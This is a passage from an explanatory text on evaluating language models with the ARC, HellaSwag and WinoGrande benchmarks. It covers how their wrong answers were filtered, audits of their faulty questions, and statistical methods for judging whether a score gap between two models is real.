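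log [ p(*x*, *y*) ÷ (p(*x*) × p(*y*)) ],

where p(*x*, *y*) is how often the two occur within ten words of each other, and p(*x*) × p(*y*) is how often they would do so by coincidence. This is pointwise mutual information again, but the program counted it from web pages, whereas the PMI scoring rule takes its probabilities from the model under test. The program averaged the measure over all pairs of phrases and chose the answer with the highest average.

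One question asks which property of air a barometer measures. Web pages often state that barometers measure air pressure, and "barometer" and "pressure" often occur together, so both programs answered correctly. The question went into the Easy Set, though one correct answer would have been enough to put it there. The question about a mineral's luster went into the Challenge Set. No sentence in the collection stated that luster can be determined by looking, and "mineral" occurs unusually often near the wrong answers "hardness" and "mass".

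Many Challenge questions therefore have a distractor that looks more closely related to the question than the right answer does. When Clark and colleagues gave the search program a different collection of science sentences, it still scored only 20.3% on the Challenge Set, below the score expected from guessing. They suspect that the same misleading matches occurred in both collections. A small language model that relies on word associations may choose the same distractors, though that is a guess. But examiners wrote all of ARC's answers, right and wrong, so a model cannot find the right one by telling human writing from machine writing, as it can on HellaSwag.

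### How a filter chose HellaSwag's wrong endings

HellaSwag replaced an earlier test called SWAG, which BERT had nearly solved within months, scoring over 86%. To find out why, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on SWAG's endings without the openings, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT had mostly learned to recognize the style of the small language model that wrote SWAG's wrong endings.

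For HellaSwag, they used a better writer and a stronger filter:

1. OpenAI's first GPT model, after extra training on captions and WikiHow articles, wrote a large pool of possible endings for each opening.
2. Each opening received its real ending and several from the pool, nine for a video caption and five for a WikiHow article.
3. The researchers split the openings at random, trained BERT-Large on 80% of them to pick out the real ending, and tested it on the other 20%.
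4. Wherever BERT easily recognized a machine-written ending in the test part, they swapped in another from the pool.
5. They repeated the process with a fresh copy of BERT and a new random split until its accuracy stopped falling.

The model that generated the wrong endings mattered as much as the filtering. When the same filtering was applied to SWAG's old endings, BERT-Large's accuracy never fell much below 75%. With endings generated by GPT, it fell to 25.5% on the captions, about the same as guessing, and to 41.1% on WikiHow.

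However, some of the surviving endings were sensible, and people scored only 60% on the captions. Paid workers therefore rated the real ending alongside five machine-written ones, and the researchers replaced the machine-written endings that the workers found realistic. Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, because a model can often learn to reject the endings that people reject.

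### How AFLite thinned WinoGrande

WinoGrande's wrong answer is always a name or noun from the sentence, so Sakaguchi and colleagues deleted whole questions rather than rewriting the wrong answers.

Paid workers wrote the WinoGrande questions as pairs of sentences, each 15 to 30 words long, with at least 70% of the words in common. To stop the workers from repeating themselves, each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article. Three other workers then checked every question. It passed if most of them answered correctly, if they agreed that one option was clearly better, and if the words around the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed.

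AFLite, the automatic filter, looked for patterns that people miss. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded. RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers called an embedding. AFLite then worked in rounds:

1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, to predict from the embedding whether the first or second option is right.
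2. Give each question a score, which is the share of correct predictions from the classifiers that had not trained on it.
3. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that those scores are at least 0.75.
4. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75, or fewer than 10,000 remain.

AFLite deleted a pair of questions in which William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because one of them is very weak (or, in the twin question, very strong). A classifier can match the unflattering word to the unflattering description without knowing anything about climbing. That is a reasonable ground for deletion, but a person would also find the question easy for legitimate reasons, and AFLite doesn't distinguish between a shortcut and an easy question.

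The filter did remove the most obvious shortcuts. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the words around the blank, it scored 52.1% on the validation set, barely above guessing.

### Why distractors from 2019 are easy now

Adversarial filtering removes only the flaws that the filter can detect. Zellers and colleagues tested this by filtering WikiHow endings with BERT-Base and then evaluating BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters. BERT-Large scored 63% on these endings, compared with about 41% on endings filtered with BERT-Large.

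They took this as a sign that stronger models alone would not solve the test. Extrapolating from the models they had, they estimated that unless algorithms improved, human-level accuracy would need a billion hours of computing on one graphics card, or over 100,000 years. Five years later, Llama3-70B scored 89.5%. In hindsight, the 63% was a reason to doubt these conclusions, since one step up in model size had recovered more than 20 points.

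The cloze format that evaluators now use for HellaSwag probably makes the old distractors even easier to reject. GPT generated them by sampling words according to their probabilities, so it occasionally picked a very unlikely word. In the cloze format, one such word sharply lowers an ending's score. A model that predicts text much better than the first GPT can therefore reject many distractors as bad writing, regardless of the opening.

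### An audit of HellaSwag

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025, revised 2026), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues checked all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set by giving each one to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with the official answer and a list of possible faults.

| Fault | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one implausible distractor | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
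| Language errors in a distractor | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Language errors in the opening | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| Language errors in the right ending | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| Several correct endings | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| Official answer is not the best one | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

"Implausible" here means nonsensical regardless of the opening. One wrong answer is advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

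These rates are approximate. Two people labeled a sample of 100 questions, and they agreed only 40% of the time on whether a question had an implausible distractor. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79% of the questions and with the other on 47%. Labels for whether a question had several correct endings were so subjective that Chizhov and colleagues left them out of their further analysis. The 1.1% rate for wrong official answers may be too low, because Gemini saw the official answer first and may have been inclined to accept it. Labels for language errors are more reliable, as the two people agreed 73% to 86% of the time, but they also depend on the labeler. A smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, found errors in only 12% of the correct endings.

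In an earlier check, which Chizhov and colleagues cite, Edwin Chen found errors in 36% of 300 HellaSwag questions. So the proportion of "faulty" questions depends heavily on what counts as a fault.

A fault affects a comparison only if it helps or harms one model more than the other. Chizhov and colleagues give separate scores for the questions with each fault, so subtracting one model's score from another's gives the gap on those questions. Here are two of the models they scored, both in the cloze format. The larger one is tuned to follow instructions.

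| Questions | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 32B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 87 | 25 |
| With an implausible distractor | 64 | 89 | 25 |
| With language errors in a distractor | 65 | 89 | 24 |
| With language errors in the opening | 59 | 82 | 23 |
| With an incoherent opening | 54 | 75 | 21 |
| With language errors in the right ending | 52 | 83 | 31 |

The most common fault raises both scores by two points and leaves the gap unchanged. Errors in the right ending widen the gap to 31 points, because they make the correct text less probable, which lowers the small model's score by ten points and the large model's by only four. Part of the larger model's lead on these questions therefore comes from its greater tolerance for typing mistakes.

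Answer length may also distort scores. Chizhov and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest of the four and 59% otherwise. They used the per-token rule, which may affect the size of this difference. The right ending is the longest in only 23% of questions, so always choosing the longest would score slightly below chance. A preference for long endings helps on some questions and hurts on others, but it can still distort a gap if one model has a stronger preference than the other.

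### Removing the question

A more revealing test is to delete the opening and have the model choose from the endings alone. The accuracy of a model that needed the opening would fall to chance, which is 25%. Chizhov and colleagues ran this test on ten models and found that about 68% of predictions stayed the same. All ten models chose the right ending without the opening on 18% of the questions.

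The 68% does not mean that the opening is useless for 68% of the questions. An ending can be both the most natural piece of text and the best continuation, in which case the model would choose it either way. The accuracy without the opening is easier to interpret. It can be added up from the published breakdown, to within a point or so of rounding:

| Model | With the opening | Without it | Difference |
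|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45 | 37 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 15 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 | 22 |

On HellaSwag, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 32B are 42 points apart with the opening and 28 points apart without it. The gap between the two 1-billion-parameter models is 17 points with the opening and 10 without. About two-thirds of the first gap and three-fifths of the second remain when the models have no situation to reason about. Much of a HellaSwag gap is therefore a difference in how well the models recognize fluent, sensible text.

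But the rest of the gap is real too. Seeing the opening raises the strongest model's score in the table by 22 points and the weakest model's by only 8, so the stronger model is also better at using it. Judging endings without the opening can also take some common sense. In the item about the bearded man, one wrong ending has him eating on a ladder while talking, which is grammatical but odd given what ladders are for.

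Leaked questions probably do not explain most of the unchanged predictions. Many of those predictions were wrong both times, and a model that had memorized the answers would not keep making the same mistakes.

### HellaSwag and WinoGrande side by side

Chizhov and colleagues packaged their checks as a free program called BenCheck and ran it on four tests with Google's Gemma 3 12B. PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, and its corrected successor, Global PIQA, both have two answer choices per question. All figures are percentages.

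| Check | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA | Global PIQA (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the question | 79.2 | 58.9 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| Accuracy without it | 64.6 | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Accuracy with filler text in its place | 52.3 | 49.0 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Predictions unchanged without the question | 58.8 | 49.6 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Questions with language errors | 35 | 39 | 20 | 3 |
| Language errors in wrong answers | 60 | 0 | 34 | 15 |

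Without the question, Gemma stays almost 40 points above chance on HellaSwag but falls to chance on WinoGrande. This is weak evidence that WinoGrande is the better test, because its design almost guarantees the result. With the whole sentence removed, the model has to choose between two bare words such as "garage" and "backyard", and nothing about either word makes it right. Sakaguchi and colleagues provide fairer evidence for WinoGrande, since they kept the words around the blank and still found RoBERTa close to chance.

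Gemma's 58.9% with the full question is also suspiciously low. *WinoWhat* reports 68% for Gemma 2 2B, an older and much smaller model, using the usual method of scoring the words after the blank. BenCheck probably scores WinoGrande differently, so its figures should not be compared with published ones.

The Global PIQA column shows that correcting the language isn't enough. Global PIQA has far fewer errors in its questions than PIQA, yet Gemma can answer even more of its items without reading the question.

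### Does it matter if HellaSwag measures fluency?

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag has low construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. People usually infer that a model with a higher HellaSwag score has more common sense. That inference is weak if a model can get most of its points without reading the description of the situation.

The main reply is that developers rarely need the inference. A team choosing between two training datasets needs a score that rises reliably as a model gets better at predicting text, and HellaSwag provides one. Its scores also vary little between nearby points in training, compared with the differences between models. Chizhov and colleagues partly agree, writing that HellaSwag "may still provide a useful engineering signal" and that the intended ending is still the most plausible one in the great majority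 of questions.

Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different uses. A two-point lead on HellaSwag can be a good reason to prefer one training dataset to another, but it is a poor reason to claim that the resulting model understands everyday situations better, unless the lead depends on the opening. Scoring the models without the opening helps to determine whether it does, and is easy to do.

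### Replacing the wrong endings

If fluency accounts for part of the score, distractors written by people should lower that score. *PERCOR* (Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues, 2025) tested this on HellaSwag with a method developed for a Persian benchmark, replacing the machine-written distractors with real endings from other questions.

To find confusing distractors, they scored every candidate by a weighted sum of its similarity to the opening, the right ending, and the two together. They tried 30 settings of the weights and kept the one that gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the lowest accuracy. For a harder version of the test, they drew three distractors at random from the ten best candidates, and for an easier version they skipped the top three and drew from the next twenty.

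| Version of HellaSwag | Fall in model accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 90% |
| Easier new distractors | 5 to 7 points | 89.5% |
| Harder new distractors | 14 to 16 points | 83% |

The two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B, lost several points on the easier version, while people lost almost none. Alikhani and colleagues infer that the models had been exploiting flaws in the machine-written endings that people did not rely on. The easier version supports this fairly well, but the harder version is less convincing because people's scores also fell, by seven points, which suggests that some of the new distractors were acceptable answers. The human scores come from 200 questions per version, so each is uncertain by four or five points. Some of GPT-4o-mini's drop also came from the method, since the researchers had chosen the weights to make it fail, but Gemma, which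 was not used to choose them, dropped by a similar amount.

Both models' scores fell by similar amounts, so the gap between them can have changed by only about two points. Bad distractors had inflated both scores but had little effect on the gap. They might not affect two models of very different strength so evenly.

### Rewriting the questions

For *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 1,600 original questions in English and Chinese, each in seven ways, and people checked the results. One original describes a woman who bends down and grabs a barbell, and the right ending is that she lifts it over her head. Its rewrites include a paraphrase, a question about why she does it, a jumbled version to put in order, and a negated version that asks what she will *not* do.

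People scored about 96% on the English questions before and after the changes. The models did much worse on the rewrites, and the gaps between them shrank:

| Pair of models, English questions | Gap on the originals | Gap on the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-72B | 22.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B | 6.3 | 1.1 |

The scoring makes it doubtful that larger models are mainly better at the original HellaSwag and only slightly better at using the same knowledge in another form. Li and colleagues scored these models in the cloze format, which suits natural endings but not answers such as "2-1-3", the correct order of three sentences. The format is also poorly suited to another of the rewrites, which adds a "none of the above" option.

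The negated questions had the lowest accuracy, averaging 9%. This is far below guessing, so the models were systematically choosing a wrong answer. The original right ending is still among the options, now as a distractor, and it is still the most natural continuation of the description. The result fits the view that cloze scoring favors fluent continuations, and it also shows that the cloze format is badly suited to negated questions.

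The average for the seven non-Chinese open models on the English rewrites rose from 41% to 60% when the prompt included three solved examples and the models wrote out their reasoning. Much of their apparent lack of knowledge had therefore come from the prompting method. The experiment is good evidence that a HellaSwag score does not carry over to other kinds of question, but weaker evidence about how much knowledge larger models have.

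### WinoGrande's twins and paraphrases

WinoGrande's paired sentences allow stricter scoring. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave a point only when a model got both sentences in a pair right. A model that always prefers the first-named person gets half the sentences right but no pairs. Guessing separately on each sentence gets 25% of pairs right.

They tested a RoBERTa model that had trained on WinoGrande:

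| Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 78.3% |
| Sentences with a twin, scored singly | 71.5% |
| The same sentences, scored by pairs | 58.5% |

Only 568 of the 1,267 validation questions have a twin in the same set. Given the first two figures, the model must have scored about 84% on the other 699, over 12 points higher than on the twins. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the unpaired sentences still contain shortcuts. AFLite may have caused some of this by deleting the more obvious member of a pair and leaving a sentence with no counterpart to expose a bias.

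The pair score adds information because the single score does not determine it. A model that answers 71.5% of single questions correctly could get anywhere from 43% of the pairs right, if each error falls in a different pair, to 71.5%, if both questions in a pair are always right or wrong together. Two models with the same single score can therefore have very different pair scores, and the one with the lower pair score more often keeps the same answer when the key word changes. RoBERTa is now only of historical interest, but the method works on any model.

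Elazar and colleagues also checked for shortcuts by deleting the two candidate nouns from each sentence, which should make it unanswerable. Their model still got 31% of WinoGrande's pairs right, compared with 40% on the older, expert-written Winograd Schema Challenge. A few shortcuts remained in WinoGrande after filtering, but fewer than in the older test.

*WinoWhat* rewrites each validation sentence so that the blank comes last. All ten models in its main comparison scored lower on the rewritten sentences, by 6 to 12 points. Llama 2 7B fell from 69% to 58% and Llama 2 70B from 78% to 70%, so the gap between them grew from 9 points to 12. The gap between the 1.3-billion and 66-billion-parameter versions of Meta's older OPT models shrank from 9 points to 5.

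The fall comes partly from the scoring, not only from the wording. When the blank is at the end, no text follows it, so the software has to score the candidate words themselves. This gives common words an advantage over rare ones, which the usual WinoGrande scoring avoids. The experiment would need the same scoring on both versions to show how much the models depend on the original phrasing.

While rewriting, the researchers removed 82 of the 1,267 questions (6.5%) as invalid, for reasons such as bad grammar or an answer that could be guessed by word association. They had doubts about another 22. Questions with no defensible answer also lower the highest score a model can legitimately get, which matters when converting gaps to a common scale.

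### An audit for comparing two models

BenCheck automates some of the checks above, but a reader who can run both models can do most of them with a short script. Chizhov and colleagues did not apply BenCheck to ARC, so a new check is most useful for comparisons on ARC.

1. **Save every answer.** Run both models on the full test in the same format, and keep each prediction along with the score of every option. Overall accuracy is not enough for the later steps.

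2. **Remove the question.** On HellaSwag, delete the activity label and the opening. On ARC, delete the question and keep the answers. On WinoGrande, delete the earlier part of the sentence but keep the words around the blank. Then compare the gap with and without the question. PMI cannot be used for this step, because it subtracts the probability that an answer has without the question, and every answer would score zero. The per-character rule works.

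3. **Check the lengths.** Work out what a program that always picked the longest answer would score, and do the same for the shortest. Then compare the two models separately on questions where the right answer is the longest and on the rest. A gap that appears in only one group probably comes from the scoring rule.

4. **Score WinoGrande by pairs.** Match the twins by their shared wording and count the pairs that each model gets entirely right. There are only 284 pairs, so one pair is worth about a third of a point.

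5. **Read the questions on which the models disagree.** Questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the gap. Suppose that on HellaSwag model A alone is right on 1,000 questions and model B alone on 598. The gap is 402 out of 10,042, or 4.0 points, and it comes entirely from those 1,598 questions. Take a random 100 from each group, mix them, and have two people answer them without seeing the official answers or which model was right. They should also mark questions with several good answers and distractors that are nonsense by themselves.

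6. **Compare the fault rates in the two groups.** If 10% of the questions are faulty in both, removing them takes away about 100 of A's wins and 60 of B's, and A's lead falls only from 402 questions to about 362. If 30% of A's wins are faulty and only 5% of B's, about 300 of A's wins and 30 of B's are in doubt. Without them, the lead falls from 402 questions to 132.

7. **Report the gap with and without the faulty questions.** Choose the criteria for deletion before seeing their effect on the gap, and state how many questions remain. Strict criteria can leave very little. Deleting every HellaSwag question that Gemini labeled as having an implausible distractor would leave about 1,500 of the 10,042, and roughly two-thirds of those would be video captions, which now make up only a third of the set.

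## Finding the smallest gap each benchmark can detect

Two equally able models rarely get the same score. One may happen to know more of the facts that ARC tests, or its training may have stopped when its score happened to be high. A gap is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than chance differences like these usually produce. The gap must be roughly 1 point on HellaSwag and 2 to 4 points on ARC and WinoGrande, depending on how carefully the evaluator compares the models.

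### Luck in the questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a huge pool of similar questions that its makers could have used instead. A model's score on the sample differs a little from its score on the whole pool. The typical size of that difference is the standard error,

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* ),

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For a model that gets 60% of ARC's 1,172 questions right, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.24. Dividing by 1,172 gives 0.000205, and the square root of that is 0.0143, or 1.4 points. About 95% of samples would put the score within 1.96 standard errors of its true value, which here means 2.8 points either way.

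The gap between two models' scores includes the error in each score. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two similar scores, that is about 1.4 times the standard error of one. The 95% margin on the gap is 1.96 times the gap's standard error, or about 2.8 times one model's standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error of one score | 95% margin on a gap |
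|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1,172 | 60% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 80% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 80% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag, OLMES sample | 1,000 | 80% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 75% | 1.2 | 3.4 |

HellaSwag's margin is small almost entirely because the benchmark has many questions. OLMES uses only 1,000 of them to save computing time, so it loses this advantage.

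Some of the gaps given earlier are within their margins. DeepSeek's two V4 base models are 2.3 points apart on HellaSwag and 2.0 on WinoGrande. The HellaSwag gap is at least twice its margin if DeepSeek used every question, but the WinoGrande gap is inside its margin. TinyLlama-1.1B leads Pythia-1.4B by four points on ARC and trails by two on ARC Easy. The margins at those scores are 3.6 and 2.8 points, so the two halves of ARC may not actually rank these models differently. NVIDIA's 5.9-point deficit to GLM-4.5 on WinoGrande is nearly four standard errors. Luck in the questions is very unlikely to explain it, even allowing for the fact that it is the widest of the ten gaps among those five models.

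The standard error for WinoGrande needs a small correction because 568 of the questions are twins and a model's answers to two twins are related. Miller's formula for grouped questions raises the standard error if a model tends to get both twins right or both wrong, and lowers it if the model keeps choosing the same name and so gets exactly one right. For the RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues tested, the standard error rises from about 1.2 to 1.3 points. Miller found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correction tripled the standard error.

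These margins don't account for faults in the test. A gap can be far larger than its margin and still come from the answer format or badly written distractors. The "pool" is also an idealization, because examiners and filtering programs chose the questions.

### Comparing answers question by question

The margins above are wider than necessary when both models answered the same questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels out of the gap. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the standard error of the gap in terms of the questions on which exactly one model is right:

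standard error of the gap = √( *a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² ) ÷ √*n*,

where *a* is the share of questions that only model A gets right and *b* is the share that only model B gets right.

Here are two invented comparisons on ARC. In both, A scores 60% and B scores 57%.

| ARC questions | Two similar models | Two dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 598 | 485 |
| Only A right | 105 | 218 |
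| Only B right | 70 | 183 |
| Both wrong | 399 | 286 |
| Gap | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 95% margin, models treated as independent | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 95% margin, answers paired | 2.2 points | 3.3 points |

The similar models disagree on 175 questions and the dissimilar ones on 401. A lead of 35 questions is hard to explain by luck for the similar pair but quite easy for the dissimilar pair. Both pairs have the same two final scores, so a reader who has only the scores cannot tell which case applies.

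A quick version of this test needs no percentages. A lead is probably real if it is larger than twice the square root of the number of questions on which the models disagree. For the similar models, this threshold is twice the square root of 175, or 26, and the lead is 35. For the dissimilar models, the threshold is 40. In the HellaSwag example from the audit above, the models disagreed on 1,598 questions and A led by 402, well above the threshold of 80.

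Published tables almost never include the answers to individual questions, so the standard error of a paired gap usually has to be estimated. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on many tests and found that this standard error is usually about equal to that of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers. Using this estimate reduces the margins to about 2.8 points on ARC, 0.8 on HellaSwag and 2.4 on WinoGrande.

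The rule comes from pairs of models with similar scores. It also fails when models are close to guessing, because their guesses agree only by chance. The wider margins are therefore safer for small models on WinoGrande and for any model that scores near 25% on ARC with lettered options. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired errors from a table of individual answers, so an evaluator who has saved the answers does not need the rule.

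If the true gap is exactly as large as the margin, half of all samples will show a smaller gap, and the evaluator will miss the difference half the time. Miller's formula for the smallest detectable gap uses a stricter standard, under which the evaluator detects a real difference four times out of five. That requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors of the gap instead of 1.96. Under Wang's rule, the smallest detectable gap is 4.0 points for ARC, 1.1 for HellaSwag and 3.4 for WinoGrande. These happen to be the same figures as the margins for independent models.

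Miller estimates that about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference. The estimate assumes that each question is scored by the probability the model gives to the right answer, which varies less than a score of right or wrong. ARC has 1,172 questions, but the smallest accuracy gap it can detect is closer to 4 points unless the two models are very similar.

### Luck in training

That is enough for someone choosing between two finished models. A team comparing two training methods or datasets also has to account for variation between training runs. Training the same model again on the same data gives a different score because the initial parameter values and the order of the training text are random.

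In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting values. Averaged over the course of training, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.80 points on ARC and 0.21 on HellaSwag. Two such models can therefore differ by 2.2 points on ARC or 0.6 on HellaSwag because of the seed alone. Madaan and colleagues did not test WinoGrande.

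These figures are smaller than the margins that allow for chance in the choice of questions. Madaan and colleagues consider them closer to what a team needs when it compares two datasets. Wang objects that repeated training runs are all tested on the same questions, so they can't show whether a lead would hold up on others. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on what the team wants to know. The choice of questions matters if the team wants to know which dataset teaches more science. It matters much less for predicting which dataset will give a large model the higher ARC score, because the large model will answer the same questions.

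The two kinds of luck usually don't need to be added together. If a different seed changes the answers to scattered questions, the paired margin already counts those changes as disagreements. Wang checked this with pairs of models that differed only in the seed. On HellaSwag, the paired test flagged fewer of these pairs as different than expected by chance. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it flagged more than expected, which means that some seeds made the whole model better or worse. A paired test therefore reliably guards against seed luck on HellaSwag, but not on every benchmark.

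HellaSwag's length also explains why its overall score is steady, since the score averages 10,042 questions. Its individual questions are much less steady. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeds affect individual questions in models of 410 million parameters, and found that HellaSwag's were among the least steady in their collection, together with those of ARC and PIQA.

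### Signal and noise

A steady test is of little use if every model gets the same score on it. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, therefore compare the steadiness of a benchmark with how far it spreads models apart. They use three definitions:

- **Signal** is the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the average score, for a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute.
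- **Noise** is the standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints, divided by their average. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.
- The **signal-to-noise ratio** is the first divided by the second.

Suppose models trained on different datasets score from 30% to 39%, with an average of 35%. The signal is the 9-point range divided by the average, or 0.257. If one model's last five checkpoints score 34.1, 35.3, 34.6, 35.6 and 34.9, their standard deviation is 0.59. Dividing that by their mean of 34.9 gives a noise of 0.017. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 15.

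Comparing the last checkpoints of one training run takes less compute than repeating the training. To test whether checkpoints are a good substitute, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with the training text in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between the last checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for order, where 1 would be a perfect match). On ARC, the last 30 checkpoints of a single model covered a range of 1.7 points, so a developer who picked the best of them could gain more than a point without improving the model.

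For a 7-billion-parameter model on ARC and HellaSwag, noise estimates from five checkpoints were within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value less than half the time. Estimates from 20 checkpoints were that close at least 97% of the time.

The main experiment tested whether the ratio predicts good decisions. It used small models and 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same 25 data recipes, each a particular choice and mixture of text. For each of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, Heineman and colleagues checked whether the small models ranked the two recipes in the same order as the large ones. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked in the same order, and random guessing would give 50%. It is another way of expressing Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that Qian and colleagues used. Their tau of −0.6 is equivalent to agreement on 20% of pairs.

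Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy (R² = 0.626). Signal alone and noise alone are poor predictors. The 63% is slightly inflated because Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 measures of spread and kept the one with the highest correlation. But the standard deviation divided by the mean did almost as well, so the finding does not depend on that choice.

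At 1 billion parameters, the ratio across the 25 recipes is 21.0 for ARC Easy, 11.8 for HellaSwag, 6.6 for ARC and 4.6 for WinoGrande. Using 150-million-parameter models to predict the order at 1 billion gives a decision accuracy of 93.0% on ARC Easy, 74.3% on HellaSwag, 83.3% on ARC and 49.7% on WinoGrande. ARC Easy is the best on both measures and WinoGrande is the worst. Decision accuracy on WinoGrande is no better than chance, probably because models with 150 million parameters score only a little above 50% on it.

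However, HellaSwag has nearly twice ARC's ratio but leads to fewer correct decisions. This may be because some recipes really help small models more than large ones on HellaSwag. More precise measurement would not remove that disagreement.

Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of several benchmarks and found that adding questions beyond about 1,000 often helped little. A subset of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy led to better decisions than all of MMLU, which has about 14 times as many. So OLMES's shortened HellaSwag is less suited to measuring a gap of 2 points than to ranking a set of very different datasets.

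### The ratio at larger sizes

For larger models, Heineman and colleagues had no set of recipes to compare, so they measured noise from the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's open model family, and signal from at least eight open base models trained with about the same compute as each OLMo 2 model.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
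| WinoGrande | 14.1 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| ARC | 9.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| ARC Easy | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

HellaSwag's signal-to-noise ratio falls by almost four-fifths between 1.5B and 32B. Its noise hardly changes, going from 0.005 to 0.003, but its signal, the gap between the best and worst models as a fraction of the average score, shrinks from 0.180 to 0.028 because strong models all score near the top of the test. WinoGrande's ratio falls much less, and by 32B it is close to HellaSwag's.

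ARC's ratio drops to 2.3 at 13B and then recovers, but the drop is probably weak evidence about ARC itself. The signal depends only on the best and worst models, so one unusual model can change it a lot in a group that may have as few as eight.

The ratios for small models also differ sharply between the two studies:

| Benchmark | 25 data recipes, 1B | Mixed open models, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 7.9 |
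| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 39.8 |
| ARC | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 14.1 |

The slight difference in size cannot explain this. The 25 recipe models have the same design and the same amount of training, so only the training text can make their scores differ. Open models with equal compute may also differ in design and in how they divide that compute between parameters and tokens, so their HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores have more reasons to vary. On ARC Easy, the recipe models' scores vary more, perhaps because the recipes differ widely in how much educational text they contain, while most developers of open models now include plenty. The noise estimates also come from different training runs, one of 100 billion tokens and the other of 4 trillion.

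A signal-to-noise ratio therefore depends on both the benchmark and the group of models. The first column is relevant to choosing training data, and the second to choosing among released models.

### Bits per byte

Accuracy discards a lot of information. In the earlier invented example about George's hands, the model assigned a log-probability of −9.0 to the right answer, "dry palms", and −8.4 to the wrong answer, "wet palms". Suppose more training raises these to −7.6 and −7.4. The model now predicts the right answer better, but without normalization it still chooses the wrong one, so its accuracy on the question is still zero.

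Bits per byte records the improvement. It is the negative log-probability of the right answer, converted to bits and divided by the answer's length in bytes:

bits per byte = −ln P(right answer given question) ÷ (0.693 × bytes in the answer).

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. An English letter or space takes one byte, so " dry palms", with the space before it, takes ten. The model's figure falls from 9.0 ÷ 6.93 = 1.30 to 7.6 ÷ 6.93 = 1.10, and lower is better. The calculation does not include the wrong answers.

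Heineman and colleagues computed the ratio and the decision accuracy for both kinds of score, again using models of 150 million parameters to predict the order at 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Ratio: accuracy | Ratio: bits per byte | Decision accuracy: accuracy | Decision accuracy: bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
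| ARC | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |

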